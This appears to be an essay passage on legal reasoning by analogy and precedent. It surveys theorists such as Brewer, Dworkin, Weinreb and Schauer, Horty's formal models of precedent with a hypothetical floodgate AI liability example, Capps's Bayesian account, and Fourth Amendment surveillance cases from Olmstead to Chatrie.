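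Brewer uses the same method to explain how judges distinguish cases. In *Mills v. Wyman*, a father promised to repay a stranger who had already nursed his dying son, then refused to pay. Earlier judges had said that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable. The Massachusetts chief judge noticed that each of those cases involved an older debt that had once been legally binding, such as one canceled by bankruptcy. The judge therefore replaced the earlier rule with a narrower one, under which a moral obligation and an earlier binding debt are together enough to make a promise enforceable. The father had a moral obligation but no earlier binding debt, so the stranger lost.

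Brewer admits that guessing the rule takes imagination, but insists that the guess is still constrained, because the rule must logically produce the result and have a plausible reason behind it. Several rules may pass both tests, as they do in *Adams*. Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman object in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017) that the first guess may rest on an unspoken preference for one side. Brewer's method would then help only if testing the guess narrows the possible outcomes more than announcing a new rule would.

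### Dworkin: principles behind the whole body of law

Ronald Dworkin thought a judge should look for the principles that best fit and justify past decisions as a whole, and decide the new case by them. He called analogy "a way of stating a conclusion, not a way of reaching one". A judge following Dworkin would test the innkeeper rule against the law on baggage, carriers and negligence generally, and might decide that *Adams* was right and *Carpenter* was a mistake.

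This account makes clear which likenesses are relevant, namely those that matter under the best principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it makes analogies too strong. If the principles behind earlier decisions bound later courts, so would analogies based on those principles, but in practice analogies do not bind courts.

### Weinreb: an ordinary skill

Lloyd Weinreb wrote *Legal Reason* (2005) to defend analogy against critics who consider it a defective form of deduction. He describes it as reasoning by example, which means solving a problem by looking at a similar problem and its solution. People do this every day, and Weinreb thinks the ability to recognize the general in the particular is innate. He complains that even Levi called analogy "flawed" but did not explain how flawed reasoning could have the good effects that Levi saw in it.

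The chapter *Steamboats, Broadcast Transmissions, and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2005) opens with *Adams*. Weinreb points out that the court stated the issue and then turned straight to innkeepers, without laying down a general rule about sleeping accommodation. He takes this as evidence that judges can see a relevant similarity without first deriving it from a rule.

Dan Priel replies in *Thinking like a lawyer* that Weinreb's evidence does not rule out suppressed rules, which people follow without stating them. Priel instead argues that analogy is justified if it reliably leads to correct results, just as a good thermometer is reliable even for people who cannot explain how it works. Priel recognizes that this defense first requires an account of what counts as a correct result in law.

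### The skeptics

Skeptics of legal analogy start from the fact that any two things are alike in countless ways. Harvard's teaching page *Legal Reasoning* gives the example of deciding how to treat the first cars if courts have held that trains are inherently dangerous and wagons are not. A car is made of metal like a train, but has four wheels like a wagon. Neither similarity matters until someone supplies a principle, for example that harder-to-control vehicles need stricter rules. The judge can then apply that principle directly to cars without comparing them to trains or wagons.

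Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, reviewed Weinreb's book and called analogy in judicial opinions "a surface phenomenon", according to *Analogies* (2006), a post on the law blog Madisonian. Posner and Weinreb also disagreed about three copyright cases on public performance (Patry, 2006, *Copyright and Analogical Reasoning*). In Posner's view, a judge reads earlier cases to find policy ideas that might suit the new one. On this view, *Adams* was about who should bear the cost of theft on steamboats, and the law on inns was a source of ideas.

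A California case from 1914 supports Posner's view. The state supreme court held elevator owners to the same high standard of care as railroads and other carriers. It described many earlier cases but, according to Schauer and Spellman, never explained why an elevator was like a train. A student note in the *Yale Law Journal* gave the reason that passengers in both put their lives in the operator's hands. This policy is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about safety that the court did not state.

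Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin go further than Posner. They hold that judges can justify a decision only by applying an authoritative rule or by ordinary moral and factual reasoning, and that analogy is not a third method. Alexander accepts that precedents bind, but only as far as they lay down rules. If the innkeeper rule covered only inns, it did not decide *Adams*, and the court had to justify a rule for steamboats another way.

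Alexander's most serious objection is that a judge reasoning by analogy has to treat the earlier decision as fixed, so an error in it spreads to new cases. In moral reasoning, by contrast, people can revise their view of an earlier example when it conflicts with a principle they trust. Judges who refused to extend the innkeeper rule to sleeping cars had a worry similar to Alexander's. They noted that the rule came from a time when innkeepers often plotted with highwaymen to rob their guests.

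The objection is strongest against a judge who extends every old decision as far as possible, which no judge has to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a principle drawn from slightly mistaken cases can still carry some weight if it is close to the right one. Alexander and Sherwin's own view also has a drawback, because strict rules leave no room for distinguishing cases. They accept this and would give up distinguishing, although lower courts do it every day.

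### Binding precedent and chosen analogy

Schauer argues that much of the confusion comes from treating precedent and analogy as the same thing. A precedent binds a judge when the same legal question comes up again, while an analogy is an example that a judge or lawyer picks because it seems useful. Schauer and Spellman compare applying a precedent to matching one 1989 Chevrolet with another, which requires no analogy because the two are identical.

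*Adams* shows how a comparison can become a binding rule. O'Brien noted that his court had already upheld a similar judgment against the same company, in an apparently unreported case. With no published opinion from his court to rely on, he argued mainly from the ship's likeness to an inn. Afterwards, a New York trial judge hearing another case of theft from a stateroom had to follow *Adams*, and later judges cited it simply as the rule for ships.

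The line between precedent and analogy is not always sharp, because courts can read a holding broadly or narrowly. O'Brien had to distinguish *Carpenter* if it covered all sleeping places on public transport, but he could have ignored it if it covered only trains. The distinction matters for superintelligent systems because a lawyer who compares one to a corporation, an employee or a tiger is offering an analogy, which a judge may refuse without disobeying any court.

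The choice of analogy need not be arbitrary. Schauer and Spellman agree with the skeptics that every analogy depends on some principle, but deny that people must be aware of it. Research on reasoning suggests that people often move directly from one example to another. A lawyer who knows the ginger beer case would see at once that a car's hidden workings resemble an opaque bottle, while most other people would see nothing in common. Lawyers learn to see this connection through their training, though Schauer and Spellman found no evidence that legal training makes people better at analogy in general.

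### Stevens: the judge as a critical listener

Katharina Stevens defends analogy as a way of checking an argument. In her doctoral thesis, *Reasoning by Precedent* (2016), she compares the judge to someone listening to an argument for repeating the earlier decision. The earlier opinion describes its facts in a way that makes the new case look similar, as the phrase "floating inn" does. The judge should first understand the comparison in its strongest form, and then ask critical questions about whether the earlier case has authority here, whether the two cases are alike in a way that matters legally, and whether any difference justifies another result.

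Stevens rejected rule-based theories as untenable in her thesis. In her later article, *Reasoning by Precedent* (2018), she thought that both rule-based and analogy-based theories could be repaired, but still preferred analogy. She argued that any realistic account leaves judges some discretion, which they should use with the best arguments on each side in view. Working through the analogy brings out the strongest case for following the precedent and makes differences between the cases easier to notice.

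Stevens also criticizes other defenders of analogy. Weinreb traces the sense of similarity to experience, but Stevens asks why that experience would be only legal and not include a judge's politics, biases or moods. Her own questions do not remove the risk that these influence the judge, but they give other people something to check. *AArm Wrestling*, which compares her account with the philosopher John Horty's formal model of precedent, concludes that the better choice depends on what a theorist wants to explain.

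### Applying the theories to a new technology

Suppose a company rents out a superintelligent system that manages people's money. An outsider tricks the system into sending a customer's savings abroad, and nobody can prove that the company was negligent. The customer's lawyer cites the innkeeper rule, because the customer had to trust the company completely and could not watch over the money. The company cites the sleeping-car rule, because its service was an optional modern convenience.

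Judges had several possible reasons to hold innkeepers strictly liable for theft. The guest was asleep, the innkeeper controlled the building, and a dishonest innkeeper could profit from the theft. Because an inn combined all of these, judges never had to decide which was essential. In a railway sleeping car, some of the reasons were present without the others, and an AI system separates them further. The company may have legal control of the system without being able to predict what it does, and may gain nothing from the theft. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, recalls that H. L. A. Hart named two obstacles to making rules for the future: we do not know what facts will arise, and we have not yet settled our aims for them. If the earlier judges had no settled aim, a later judge cannot find one by reading their opinions more closely.

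Old opinions are also flawed as evidence because, as Alexander points out, a later court knows an earlier case only through the facts the earlier judge thought worth recording. A judge deciding a case about an inn would not have recorded whether the innkeeper could understand the night porter's reasoning.

The theories differ on what a court would do with the stolen savings. Levi would expect the court to stretch an existing label, such as "innkeeper" or "agent", which later cases would eventually break down. Sunstein would expect a narrow ruling on this customer and this theft if the judges share an intuition about who should pay, but they may not, since nobody has grown up with such systems. The ordinary skill Weinreb describes also depends on experience, so it should be least reliable here. Priel's test would be hard to apply because there is no record of good or bad results to check.

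In Brewer's account, a judge could find several rules that fit every earlier case and would have to choose among them by their justifications. In Dworkin's, the judge would appeal to a more general principle, perhaps that those who profit from a risk should pay for it. Caputo observes that values matter more in a decision when the new case differs greatly from precedent, which fits both accounts. Posner, Alexander and Sherwin hold that the judge would be making policy and should say so. If so, evidence about how often such thefts happen and who could prevent them most cheaply would help more than another comparison with inns.

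Under all of these theories, the judge in the new case has to decide which similarity matters on facts the earlier court never considered. Some theorists suggest asking what the earlier court would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that judges sometimes ask this but have no duty to, and in the stolen savings case the question may have no answer.

Courts do not always apply a rule to a new technology, even when doing so would serve the rule's clear purpose. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court considered a law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The defendant had moved a stolen airplane, which is even easier to take out of state than a car. The Court held that the law did not cover airplanes, because the listed examples called to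 mind vehicles that run on land.

### What theory can settle without evidence about judges

A likeness between two cases never justifies a result by itself. Argument alone is enough to show this, and Schauer and Spellman find little dispute about it. It is therefore fair to ask anyone who compares a superintelligent system to a corporation or an animal why the shared feature matters.

A premise in a legal analogy can also be ambiguous. In a talk for ArgLab, a research group in Lisbon, Luís Duarte d'Almeida asked how to read the claim that innkeepers were liable because their guests were exposed to theft. It may only report why courts held innkeepers liable, or it may claim that exposure to theft is a good reason to hold them liable. Duarte d'Almeida prefers the first reading, but a report about past courts does not establish what a court should do about steamboats. The second reading supports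 the conclusion, but then the skeptics can ask why the argument still needs the comparison with inns.

Philosophical argument cannot show how often judges reason from one example to another, or whether a comparison ever changes their minds. Stevens sets these psychological questions aside and studies only what would justify a decision. Schauer and Spellman treat how often courts use real analogy as an open empirical question, which researchers can study through experiments on judges. Published opinions are weak evidence of how judges reached a result, because judges write them to justify it. O'Brien's opinion records the reasons he was willing to give, but not whether he thought of the inn before or after deciding that Adams should get his money back.

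## Formal models of when an earlier case binds

Theorists of legal analogy disagree about how judges recognize relevant similarities. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have studied a narrower question. They start from a given list of each case's important facts and the side each fact favors, and ask which outcomes the earlier decisions leave open. Their answers are precise enough for mathematical proofs, and show when a new fact allows a later court to depart from an earlier decision and when it does not.

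### From HYPO to lists of factors

The work began with HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley developed in his doctoral research with Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. It produced arguments about trade secret disputes, in which a company accuses a rival of misusing confidential information. HYPO compared cases along scales called dimensions, such as how many outsiders the company had told its secret. The more it had told, the weaker its claim.

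HYPO argued in three steps. It cited a past case for one side, answered it for the other side by listing differences or citing a case with the opposite result, and then replied for the first side. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) recommended using past cases this way in fields that lack strong causal theories. *HYPO'S legacy* (Bench-Capon, 2017) introduces some of the research that followed, including programs that search for relevant cases or predict outcomes.

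CATO, a later program for teaching law students, mostly replaced the scales with factors. A factor is a fact that counts for one side of a dispute and is either present or absent. CATO has thirteen for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). For example, it favors the company if the defendant bribed one of its employees, and it favors the defendant if anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

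### The result model

Once a case is a list of factors and a winner, it is possible to define exactly when it decides another case. The philosopher John Horty did this in 2004 with the result model. A precedent won by one side forces the same result in a new case if two conditions hold:

- Every factor that favored the winner in the old case is present in the new one.
- Every factor against that side in the new case was already present in the old one.

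Let W(case) be the set of factors in a case that favor the side that won the precedent, and L(case) the set of factors against that side. The precedent binds if W(old) ⊆ W(new) and L(new) ⊆ L(old), where ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case is then at least as strong for that side as the old one. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori* and have used it in, for example, *Chatrie*, a dispute over phone location data.

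This test does not use the court's explanation. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) connects the model to the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, who thought a precedent's force comes from its important facts and outcome, not from how the judge worded the reasons.

Precedents can also conflict under this test. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a trade secrets example in which a company wins one case and then loses a second, even though the second has more factors in the company's favor and fewer against it. The first decision can then require the company to win a third case while the second requires the defendant to win it. Real courts would ask which court decided each case and when, but the simple model doesn't include that information.

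### The reason model

Horty's reason model, published in 2011, also uses the reason the court gave. Suppose the court decides for one side and states a reason consisting of one or more factors in that side's favor. The decision ranks this reason above any opposing factor or combination of opposing factors in the case. Any larger set of factors that includes the stated reason also ranks above them.

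A later court may decide for a side only if it can give a reason that does not reverse any ranking from an earlier case. If every available reason for one side would reverse such a ranking, the other side must win.

In these models, a court can depart from an applicable precedent only by citing at least one factor that the earlier case lacked. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that two models of precedent that seem different are equivalent. In one, courts must respect the ranking of reasons set by earlier decisions. In the other, a court may distinguish an earlier case by narrowing its rule, but the narrowed rule must still fit the earlier results. Horty prefers to think of courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, one dispute at a time.

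### A worked example

Imagine a company that uses an autonomous system to run the floodgates on a river. The system opens a gate at the wrong moment and floods a farm, and the farmer sues the company. The court finds three factors:

- *Warned*, for the farmer: an engineer had told the company about the fault.
- *Profit*, for the farmer: the company earned money from running the system.
- *Certified*, for the company: an independent inspector had approved the system.

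The farmer wins, and the court gives *warned* as its reason. The decision ranks *warned* above *certified*. Four more farmers then sue over similar floods. The table compares their cases under Horty's two models and under a strict rule that every operator who was warned is liable.

| New case | Change from the first case | Result model | Reason model | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty control room | Adds *unattended*, for the farmer | Farmer must win | Farmer must win | Farmer must win |
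| Incomprehensible system | Adds *incomprehensible*, for the operator | Court is free | Court is free | Farmer must win |
| Charity as operator | Lacks *profit* | Court is free | Farmer must win | Farmer must win |
| No warning | Lacks *warned* | Court is free | Court is free | Court is free |

The empty control room strengthens the farmer's case. Certification is still the only factor in the operator's favor, and the first court found it insufficient, so the precedent binds under every model.

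If no human can follow the system's reasoning, the operator has a new factor in its favor, *incomprehensible*. It might argue that nobody could have used the engineer's warning to predict what the system would do. The first court never weighed this factor against a warning, so under the reason model the second court may still decide for either the farmer or the operator. To decide for the operator, it has to rely on *incomprehensible*, because relying on *certified* alone would reverse the existing ranking.

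Horty's two models give different results in the charity's case. The result model leaves the court free to decide either way, because *profit* is missing and the case is therefore weaker for the farmer than the first one. Under the reason model the farmer must win, because the first court relied on the warning, not on profit, and the charity has only its certificate to set against the warning. That result depends on the wording of the first opinion. If the court had given both *warned* and *profit* as its reason, the charity could have won.

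Suppose the court in the case of the incomprehensible system decides for the operator and gives *incomprehensible* as its reason. That reason then ranks above *warned*. The next farmer to sue a warned operator of such a system must lose, unless a new factor, such as *unattended*, favors the farmer. Mullins stresses that distinguishing a precedent adds rankings without removing any. An early ruling on incomprehensible systems would therefore limit courts that later hear quite different disputes about them.

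### What a strict rule would require

Rigoni (2014), in *Legal Rules, Legal Reasoning, and Nonmonotonic Logic*, describes how theorists such as Schauer, Alexander and Sherwin understand precedent. In their account, a judge extracts a rule from the earlier opinion and follows it if its conditions are met. Suppose a court has held that adult bookstores in residential neighborhoods are a nuisance. A later judge needs to know only whether the business is an adult bookstore and whether the neighborhood is residential. If either answer is no, the judge may decide the case freely.

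Under this approach, every floodgate operator that was warned is liable, however hard its system is to understand. Only a court with the power to overrule the first decision could change that. The advantage is that operators and farmers would know the result before going to court.

But such a rule can cover too much. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, imagines a buyer who pays $50 for fifty widgets under an oral agreement and wins in court when the seller fails to deliver. If the decision laid down a strict rule that oral agreements are enforceable, later courts would have to enforce all of them. Under the reason model, the rule is a default that holds until a court finds a new reason that outweighs it. For a technology whose important features are still unknown, a default looks safer than a strict rule, though it gives operators less certainty about when they will have to pay.

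### Rereading the earlier case

Courts also avoid precedents by reading them more narrowly. Under the former English doctrine of common employment, an employer did not have to pay when one employee injured another. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reread the old cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity. In the floodgate example, a judge who wanted the charity to win could say that the first decision rested on both the warning and the profit.

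Mullins proves that the reason model collapses into the result model if courts may freely add factors to a precedent's stated reason. A court can keep adding factors until the reason includes everything that favored the winner. The precedent then binds only in cases that contain all of those factors and no new factor for the other side. These are exactly the result model's conditions, so the reasons that earlier courts gave no longer constrain later courts.

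Mullins treats such rereading as a limited form of overruling. It removes a ranking that the earlier court set, but the first farmer's win stands, and *warned* and *profit* together still outrank *certified*. Mullins suggests that only courts with the power to overrule should be able to reread cases this way. The collapse would then mainly affect the highest courts.

A precedent also becomes harder to reread once later cases have applied it. Suppose a second court had ruled against a charity whose control room was empty, giving *warned* as its reason. A judge could not then say that both decisions depended on profit, because the charity made none. The judge could still reread only the first decision, but Mullins thinks this would look unprincipled. A precedent about a new technology lacks this protection at first, because no other court has applied it.

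### Factors that come in degrees

Some facts are matters of degree, so a list of factors that are either present or absent cannot fully capture them. A warning may arrive two days or ten minutes before the flood, and experts may be able to follow most of a system's reasoning but not all of it. The result model adapts easily to such facts. For the earlier case to bind, the new case must be at least as strong for the earlier winner as the old case was on every scale.

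The reason model is harder to adapt. Suppose the first operator had forty hours' notice and a later one had thirty-nine. The later operator can argue that it had less than forty hours, which was not true in the first case. If this counts as a new factor in its favor, almost any small difference lets a court avoid following the precedent, and the stated reason again stops mattering.

Rigoni (2018) addresses this with a switching point, the place on a scale where a fact stops helping one side and starts helping the other. If operators need an hour to close the gates by hand, the switching point is one hour. Thirty-nine hours' notice still favors the farmer, so the operator cannot cite it as a reason to win. Ten minutes' notice favors the operator and could free the court from the precedent. The first court can also decide how far its ruling reaches by relying on "at least an hour's notice"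 rather than the full forty hours.

Lawyers may agree that a less comprehensible system makes it harder to blame the operator, yet find it difficult to agree on the switching point, where incomprehensibility begins to count in the operator's favor. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint* (2023), think that models of precedent do not need degrees at all. In their account, a court uses the scale earlier, when it decides whether a factor is present. It would ask whether ten minutes was enough time to act, answer yes or no, and only then turn to the precedents. This keeps the theory simple, but the court has to answer the hardest question about a partly comprehensible system before the formal constraint applies.

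### Capps: treating the holding as true

On Horty's models, earlier decisions often leave a court free to decide either way, with no guidance on how to choose. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that precedent can offer more guidance. Standard theories limit a precedent's legal effect to cases within its holding, yet judges constantly argue from precedents to cases outside it. Capps explains this by arguing that to respect a precedent, a judge must, for the purposes of the case, treat its holding as true and adjust other beliefs to fit.

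The adjustment follows Bayesian reasoning, a standard method for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. Capps imagines a trial judge in 1971 who is waiting for the Supreme Court to decide in *Bivens* whether people can sue federal agents for unconstitutional searches under the Fourth Amendment, which does not mention such lawsuits. The judge has a similar case under the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. The judge doubts that either amendment allows lawsuits, but thinks that if one does, the other probably does too.

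| Possibility | Judge's confidence before *Bivens* | After *Bivens* |
|---|---|---|
| Both amendments allow lawsuits | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Only the Fourth does | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Only the Third does | 0.05 | 0 |
| Neither does | 0.80 | 0 |

The Supreme Court then holds that the Fourth Amendment allows lawsuits. The judge rules out the two possibilities in which it does not, and scales up the probabilities of the other two so that they add up to one, keeping their ratio of two to one. The judge's confidence that the Third Amendment allows lawsuits rises from 0.15 (0.10 + 0.05) to 0.67 (0.10 ÷ 0.15). Since this is more than half, the judge should let the case proceed, although *Bivens* was not about soldiers in people's homes.

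The result depends on what the judge believed before *Bivens*. Suppose a second judge assigns a probability of 0.03 to both amendments allowing lawsuits and 0.12 to only the Fourth allowing them. After *Bivens*, this judge's confidence that the Third Amendment allows lawsuits is 0.20 (0.03 ÷ 0.15), so the judge should dismiss the case. Capps uses this to explain why judges with different politics can disagree in good faith about whether to extend a precedent.

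The reason model leaves the court free to choose either side in the case of the incomprehensible floodgate system. On Capps's theory, the judge must ask how likely it is that the farmer should win, assuming the first decision was correct. A judge who thinks operators are liable because they take a known risk will probably extend the decision, while one who thinks they are liable because they could have fixed the fault probably will not. Each judge is bound to one answer, but the farmer cannot know which answer applies without knowing the judge's view of why operators are liable.

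Capps's theory also bears on Alexander's worry that analogy spreads old mistakes. Under it, a judge who thinks a binding precedent is wrong should decide the new case as someone convinced of the precedent's holding would, rather than extend the precedent automatically or confine it as tightly as possible. Even a decision in which the judges agree on the winner but not on the reasons has some effect, because later judges must treat the outcome as correct and consider what else would be true if it were.

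Capps presents Bayesian updating as an ideal rather than a description of how judges think, because nobody has exact and consistent probabilities for every legal question. On familiar subjects, judges' starting beliefs at least rest on long experience with similar disputes. Without that experience, two careful judges could start far apart and remain far apart after reading the same precedent.

### Choosing the factors

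All of Horty's results depend on a list of factors that somebody has to write. Rigoni notes that the reason model does not specify how to extract factors from an opinion. Researchers who test such models often code the cases by hand, and Rigoni warns that this gives them a chance to "rig the game".

The result in the floodgate example depends on this step. The example treated *incomprehensible* as a factor for the operator, so the precedent did not bind the court. But one could equally argue that a company should not put a system in charge of a river if nobody can understand it, which makes *incomprehensible* a factor for the farmer. The farmer's case is then stronger than the first one, and the farmer must win under both of Horty's models, even though the facts and the precedent are the same.

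A missing factor raises a similar problem. Under the reason model, the charity had to pay because the absence of profit was not treated as a factor. If a lawyer persuades the court that operating without profit is a factor for the charity, the court is again free to decide either way. Mullins accepts that the absence of a factor sometimes favors the other side but thinks this cannot be a general rule. For example, a defendant in a trade secrets case does not gain support merely because it did not bribe anyone.

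Alexander's point about unrecorded facts also applies here. The first company's system may have been impossible to follow too, even though the opinion does not mention it. If the later court assumes that any fact missing from the opinion was absent, *incomprehensible* is new and the first case does not bind the court. If the court instead adds *incomprehensible* to the facts of the first case, the farmer won that case despite it and must win again.

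The models also usually pool all of a case's factors for each side, whichever legal issue they concern. Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue in *Precedential Constraint* (2021) that the models should handle each issue separately. Otherwise, a new factor about how much the flood cost the farmer might free the court to reconsider whether the operator was at fault, even though the cost has no bearing on fault.

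Computers can predict outcomes without a list of factors written by people. Rigoni describes a program from 2016 that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and explained its predictions with lists of common words. For cases about conditions in detention, the list began "prison, detainee, visit, well, regard". These words may help to predict a ruling, but a judge could not give them as reasons for it. Today's language models can suggest much better factors, though a court would still have to decide whether to accept them and which side each one favors.

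Rigoni recommends testing models of precedent against large collections of cases, because a theorist can find a single case to illustrate almost any theory. Researchers can do this for trade secrets, where courts have weighed the same kinds of facts for decades, but not yet for superintelligent systems.

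## Searches and surveillance: from wiretaps to phone location data

The formal models start from a list of relevant facts, but in cases about police surveillance, judges have had to draw up that list themselves for one new device after another. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant for a search, and to get one they must show a magistrate probable cause and describe what they are looking for. If a technique is not a search, the amendment does not limit it. So for a century, lawyers have argued about whether using each new device is like something courts already call a search.

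### Wiretaps and sealed letters

The defendants in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) sold liquor during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped eight telephones for nearly five months and filled 775 typewritten pages with notes of the calls. They attached the taps in the basement of an office building and on public streets, without entering the defendants' property.

The defendants compared a telephone call to a sealed letter, which the Supreme Court had protected in 1878. Chief Justice William Howard Taft rejected the comparison because the government carried the mail and forbade anyone else to do so, and because a letter was a paper, one of the things the Fourth Amendment lists. He compared telephone wires to highways, which are not part of a house just because they lead to it. The agents had not entered the defendants' property or taken anything tangible, so the Court found, by five votes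 to four, that there had been no search.

Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, saw no essential difference between a sealed letter and a private call. He thought wiretapping was, if anything, worse, because it exposes the people at both ends of the line and everyone else who calls. Taft's distinctions between letters and calls were accurate, but they mattered only to a judge who read the amendment as a list of protected objects, and Brandeis read it as protecting against government intrusion by any means. He expected science to produce stronger tools, perhaps including ways of exploring "unexpressed beliefs, thoughts and emotions".

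Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes also dissented, but he chose neither comparison. Wiretapping was a crime in Washington State, where the agents had worked, and Holmes thought no body of precedents settled whether the government could use evidence its officers had obtained by crime. He weighed catching criminals against having an honest government, and called it "a less evil" to let some criminals escape.

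### The telephone booth

The Court abandoned Taft's approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth and overheard Katz passing on gambling information. The two sides argued over whether a phone booth belonged with the places courts had protected or with those they had not. The Court refused to decide the case that way, because the amendment "protects people, not places".

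The Court still used comparisons. The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so anyone could see Katz inside. The Court replied that he had wanted to keep out "the uninvited ear", not the eye, and that a caller who shuts the door deserves the same protection as a person in an office, a friend's apartment or a taxi. People reasonably rely on all of these places for private conversation. Justice John Marshall Harlan turned this idea into the test that courts still use, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

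Justice Hugo Black, the only dissenter, saw wiretapping as just eavesdropping by telephone. Eavesdroppers had listened under the eaves of houses long before 1791, and the framers knew about them but did not mention them in the amendment. Eavesdropping was a closer comparison than a taxi, but it mattered only if the framers' silence was a decision to allow eavesdropping.

### Banks, telephone exchanges and beepers

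Harlan's test did not always favor privacy. Justice Byron White noted in *Katz* that anyone who confides in another person risks betrayal, and that the amendment does not protect against a friend who talks to the police. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court extended this reasoning to banks. A customer who hands over checks and deposit slips takes the risk that the bank will pass them on, so it is not a search when police get them from the bank.

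*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same rule to the numbers a person dials. Smith could object that no human at the telephone company had listened to him. The Court answered that automatic switching equipment was "merely the modern counterpart of the operator" who used to connect calls by hand, so disclosure to a machine counted as disclosure to a person. Lawyers call the combined rule the third-party doctrine.

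In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin using a beeper, a simple radio transmitter. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen the car. The defendant warned that the same reasoning would permit constant surveillance of everyone. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology ever made that possible. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search.

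### Heat, satellites and pockets

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The dissenters compared this to a passerby noticing that snow melts faster on one roof than on others. The majority compared it to an officer opening the front door a crack and seeing only a rug, which is a search even if the rug reveals nothing private. The majority wanted to preserve the degree of privacy from government that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

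The justices disagreed more openly about comparisons in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by satellite for four weeks. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the fact that police had physically attached the tracker to the car, and imagined an eighteenth-century constable hiding in a coach to follow its movements. Justice Samuel Alito replied that this would have taken "either a gigantic coach, a very tiny constable, or both". Five justices, including Alito, relied in separate opinions on how long the police had watched. Following a car for weeks had once cost so much that people could safely assume the police would not do it.

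In *Riley v. California* (2014), police stopped a driver for expired registration tags, arrested him, and searched his cell phone without a warrant. Courts had long let officers search the pockets of people they arrest and look inside a cigarette pack found there, and the government argued that a phone was no different. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that this was like calling a horseback ride "materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon" (quoted on the *Riley v. California* page of EPIC, a privacy group).

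Roberts pointed out the difference in size and also considered the reasons for the old rule. Officers may search pockets because a suspect might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence, but he observed that data on a phone "can endanger no one", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014). The reasons for the old rule therefore mostly didn't apply to phones, and searching a phone invaded privacy far more than searching a wallet or purse. The decision was unanimous, although the justices had often divided over other devices.

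### *Carpenter* and the lower courts

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a man suspected of robbing electronics stores. Police obtained records from his wireless carriers showing which cell towers his phone had used. The government compared these records to the bank slips in *Miller* and the dialed numbers in *Smith*. The Court, by five votes to four, thought they were more like the satellite tracking in *Jones*.

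The Court had two main reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter*. Location records reveal much more than a list of dialed numbers, and people do not really share them, because a phone produces them automatically and modern life is hard without one. Roberts also rejected a comparison between carriers and ordinary witnesses. Constitutional Law Reporter's *SCOTUS Rules Police Need Warrant for Cell Phone Location Data* quotes him as writing that, unlike a nosy neighbor, carriers "are ever alert, and their memory is nearly infallible". The Court had treated a machine as equivalent to the human it replaced in *Smith*, but now took the machine's superior memory as a reason to treat it differently.

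The Court called its decision narrow. The decision did not cover security cameras or, according to Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), other business records that might reveal where someone had been. The Court held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

Lower courts then had to decide what else the ruling covered. Matthew Tokson, in *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (2022), examined more than 800 federal and state rulings that cited the decision between June 2018 and March 2021. He found that courts relied most on how revealing the data was, how much of it the police had obtained, and whether people had disclosed it automatically. These factors give some structure to an opinion many lawyers had found vague. But the rulings cover only disputes that reached a judge, so we cannot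 tell from them how often police changed their practices to avoid a court challenge.

### *Chatrie*: "as well or better"

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, but witnesses had seen the robber apparently talking on a cell phone, and a camera had recorded it. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones inside a marked area at a certain time, and sent it to Google. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union.

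Google first gave the police anonymous location data for 19 users who had been inside the circle during a one-hour period. The officers then picked nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had gone over two hours, inside or outside the circle. Finally, Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search when they obtained data from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had switched on. Writing for five justices, Justice Elena Kagan argued that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied to Location History "as well or better". The table uses figures from the opinions.

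| | Cell-site records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A sector of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 meters |
| Entries per day | 101 on average | About 720 |
| Height | Not recorded | Can show which floor a phone is on |
| Who uses the record | The carrier | Google and the phone's owner |
| How recording starts | Automatically | The owner switches it on |
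| Period covered | 127 days from one carrier; an order to another covered seven | Two hours |

The first four rows support Kagan. She treated the fourth as especially important, because people use Location History to remember a restaurant or retrace a vacation, and can edit it. She therefore compared it to a personal journal, or to the emails and photographs that people keep on a company's servers. Both kinds of location record also let police trace anyone's past movements without having decided in advance whom to follow.

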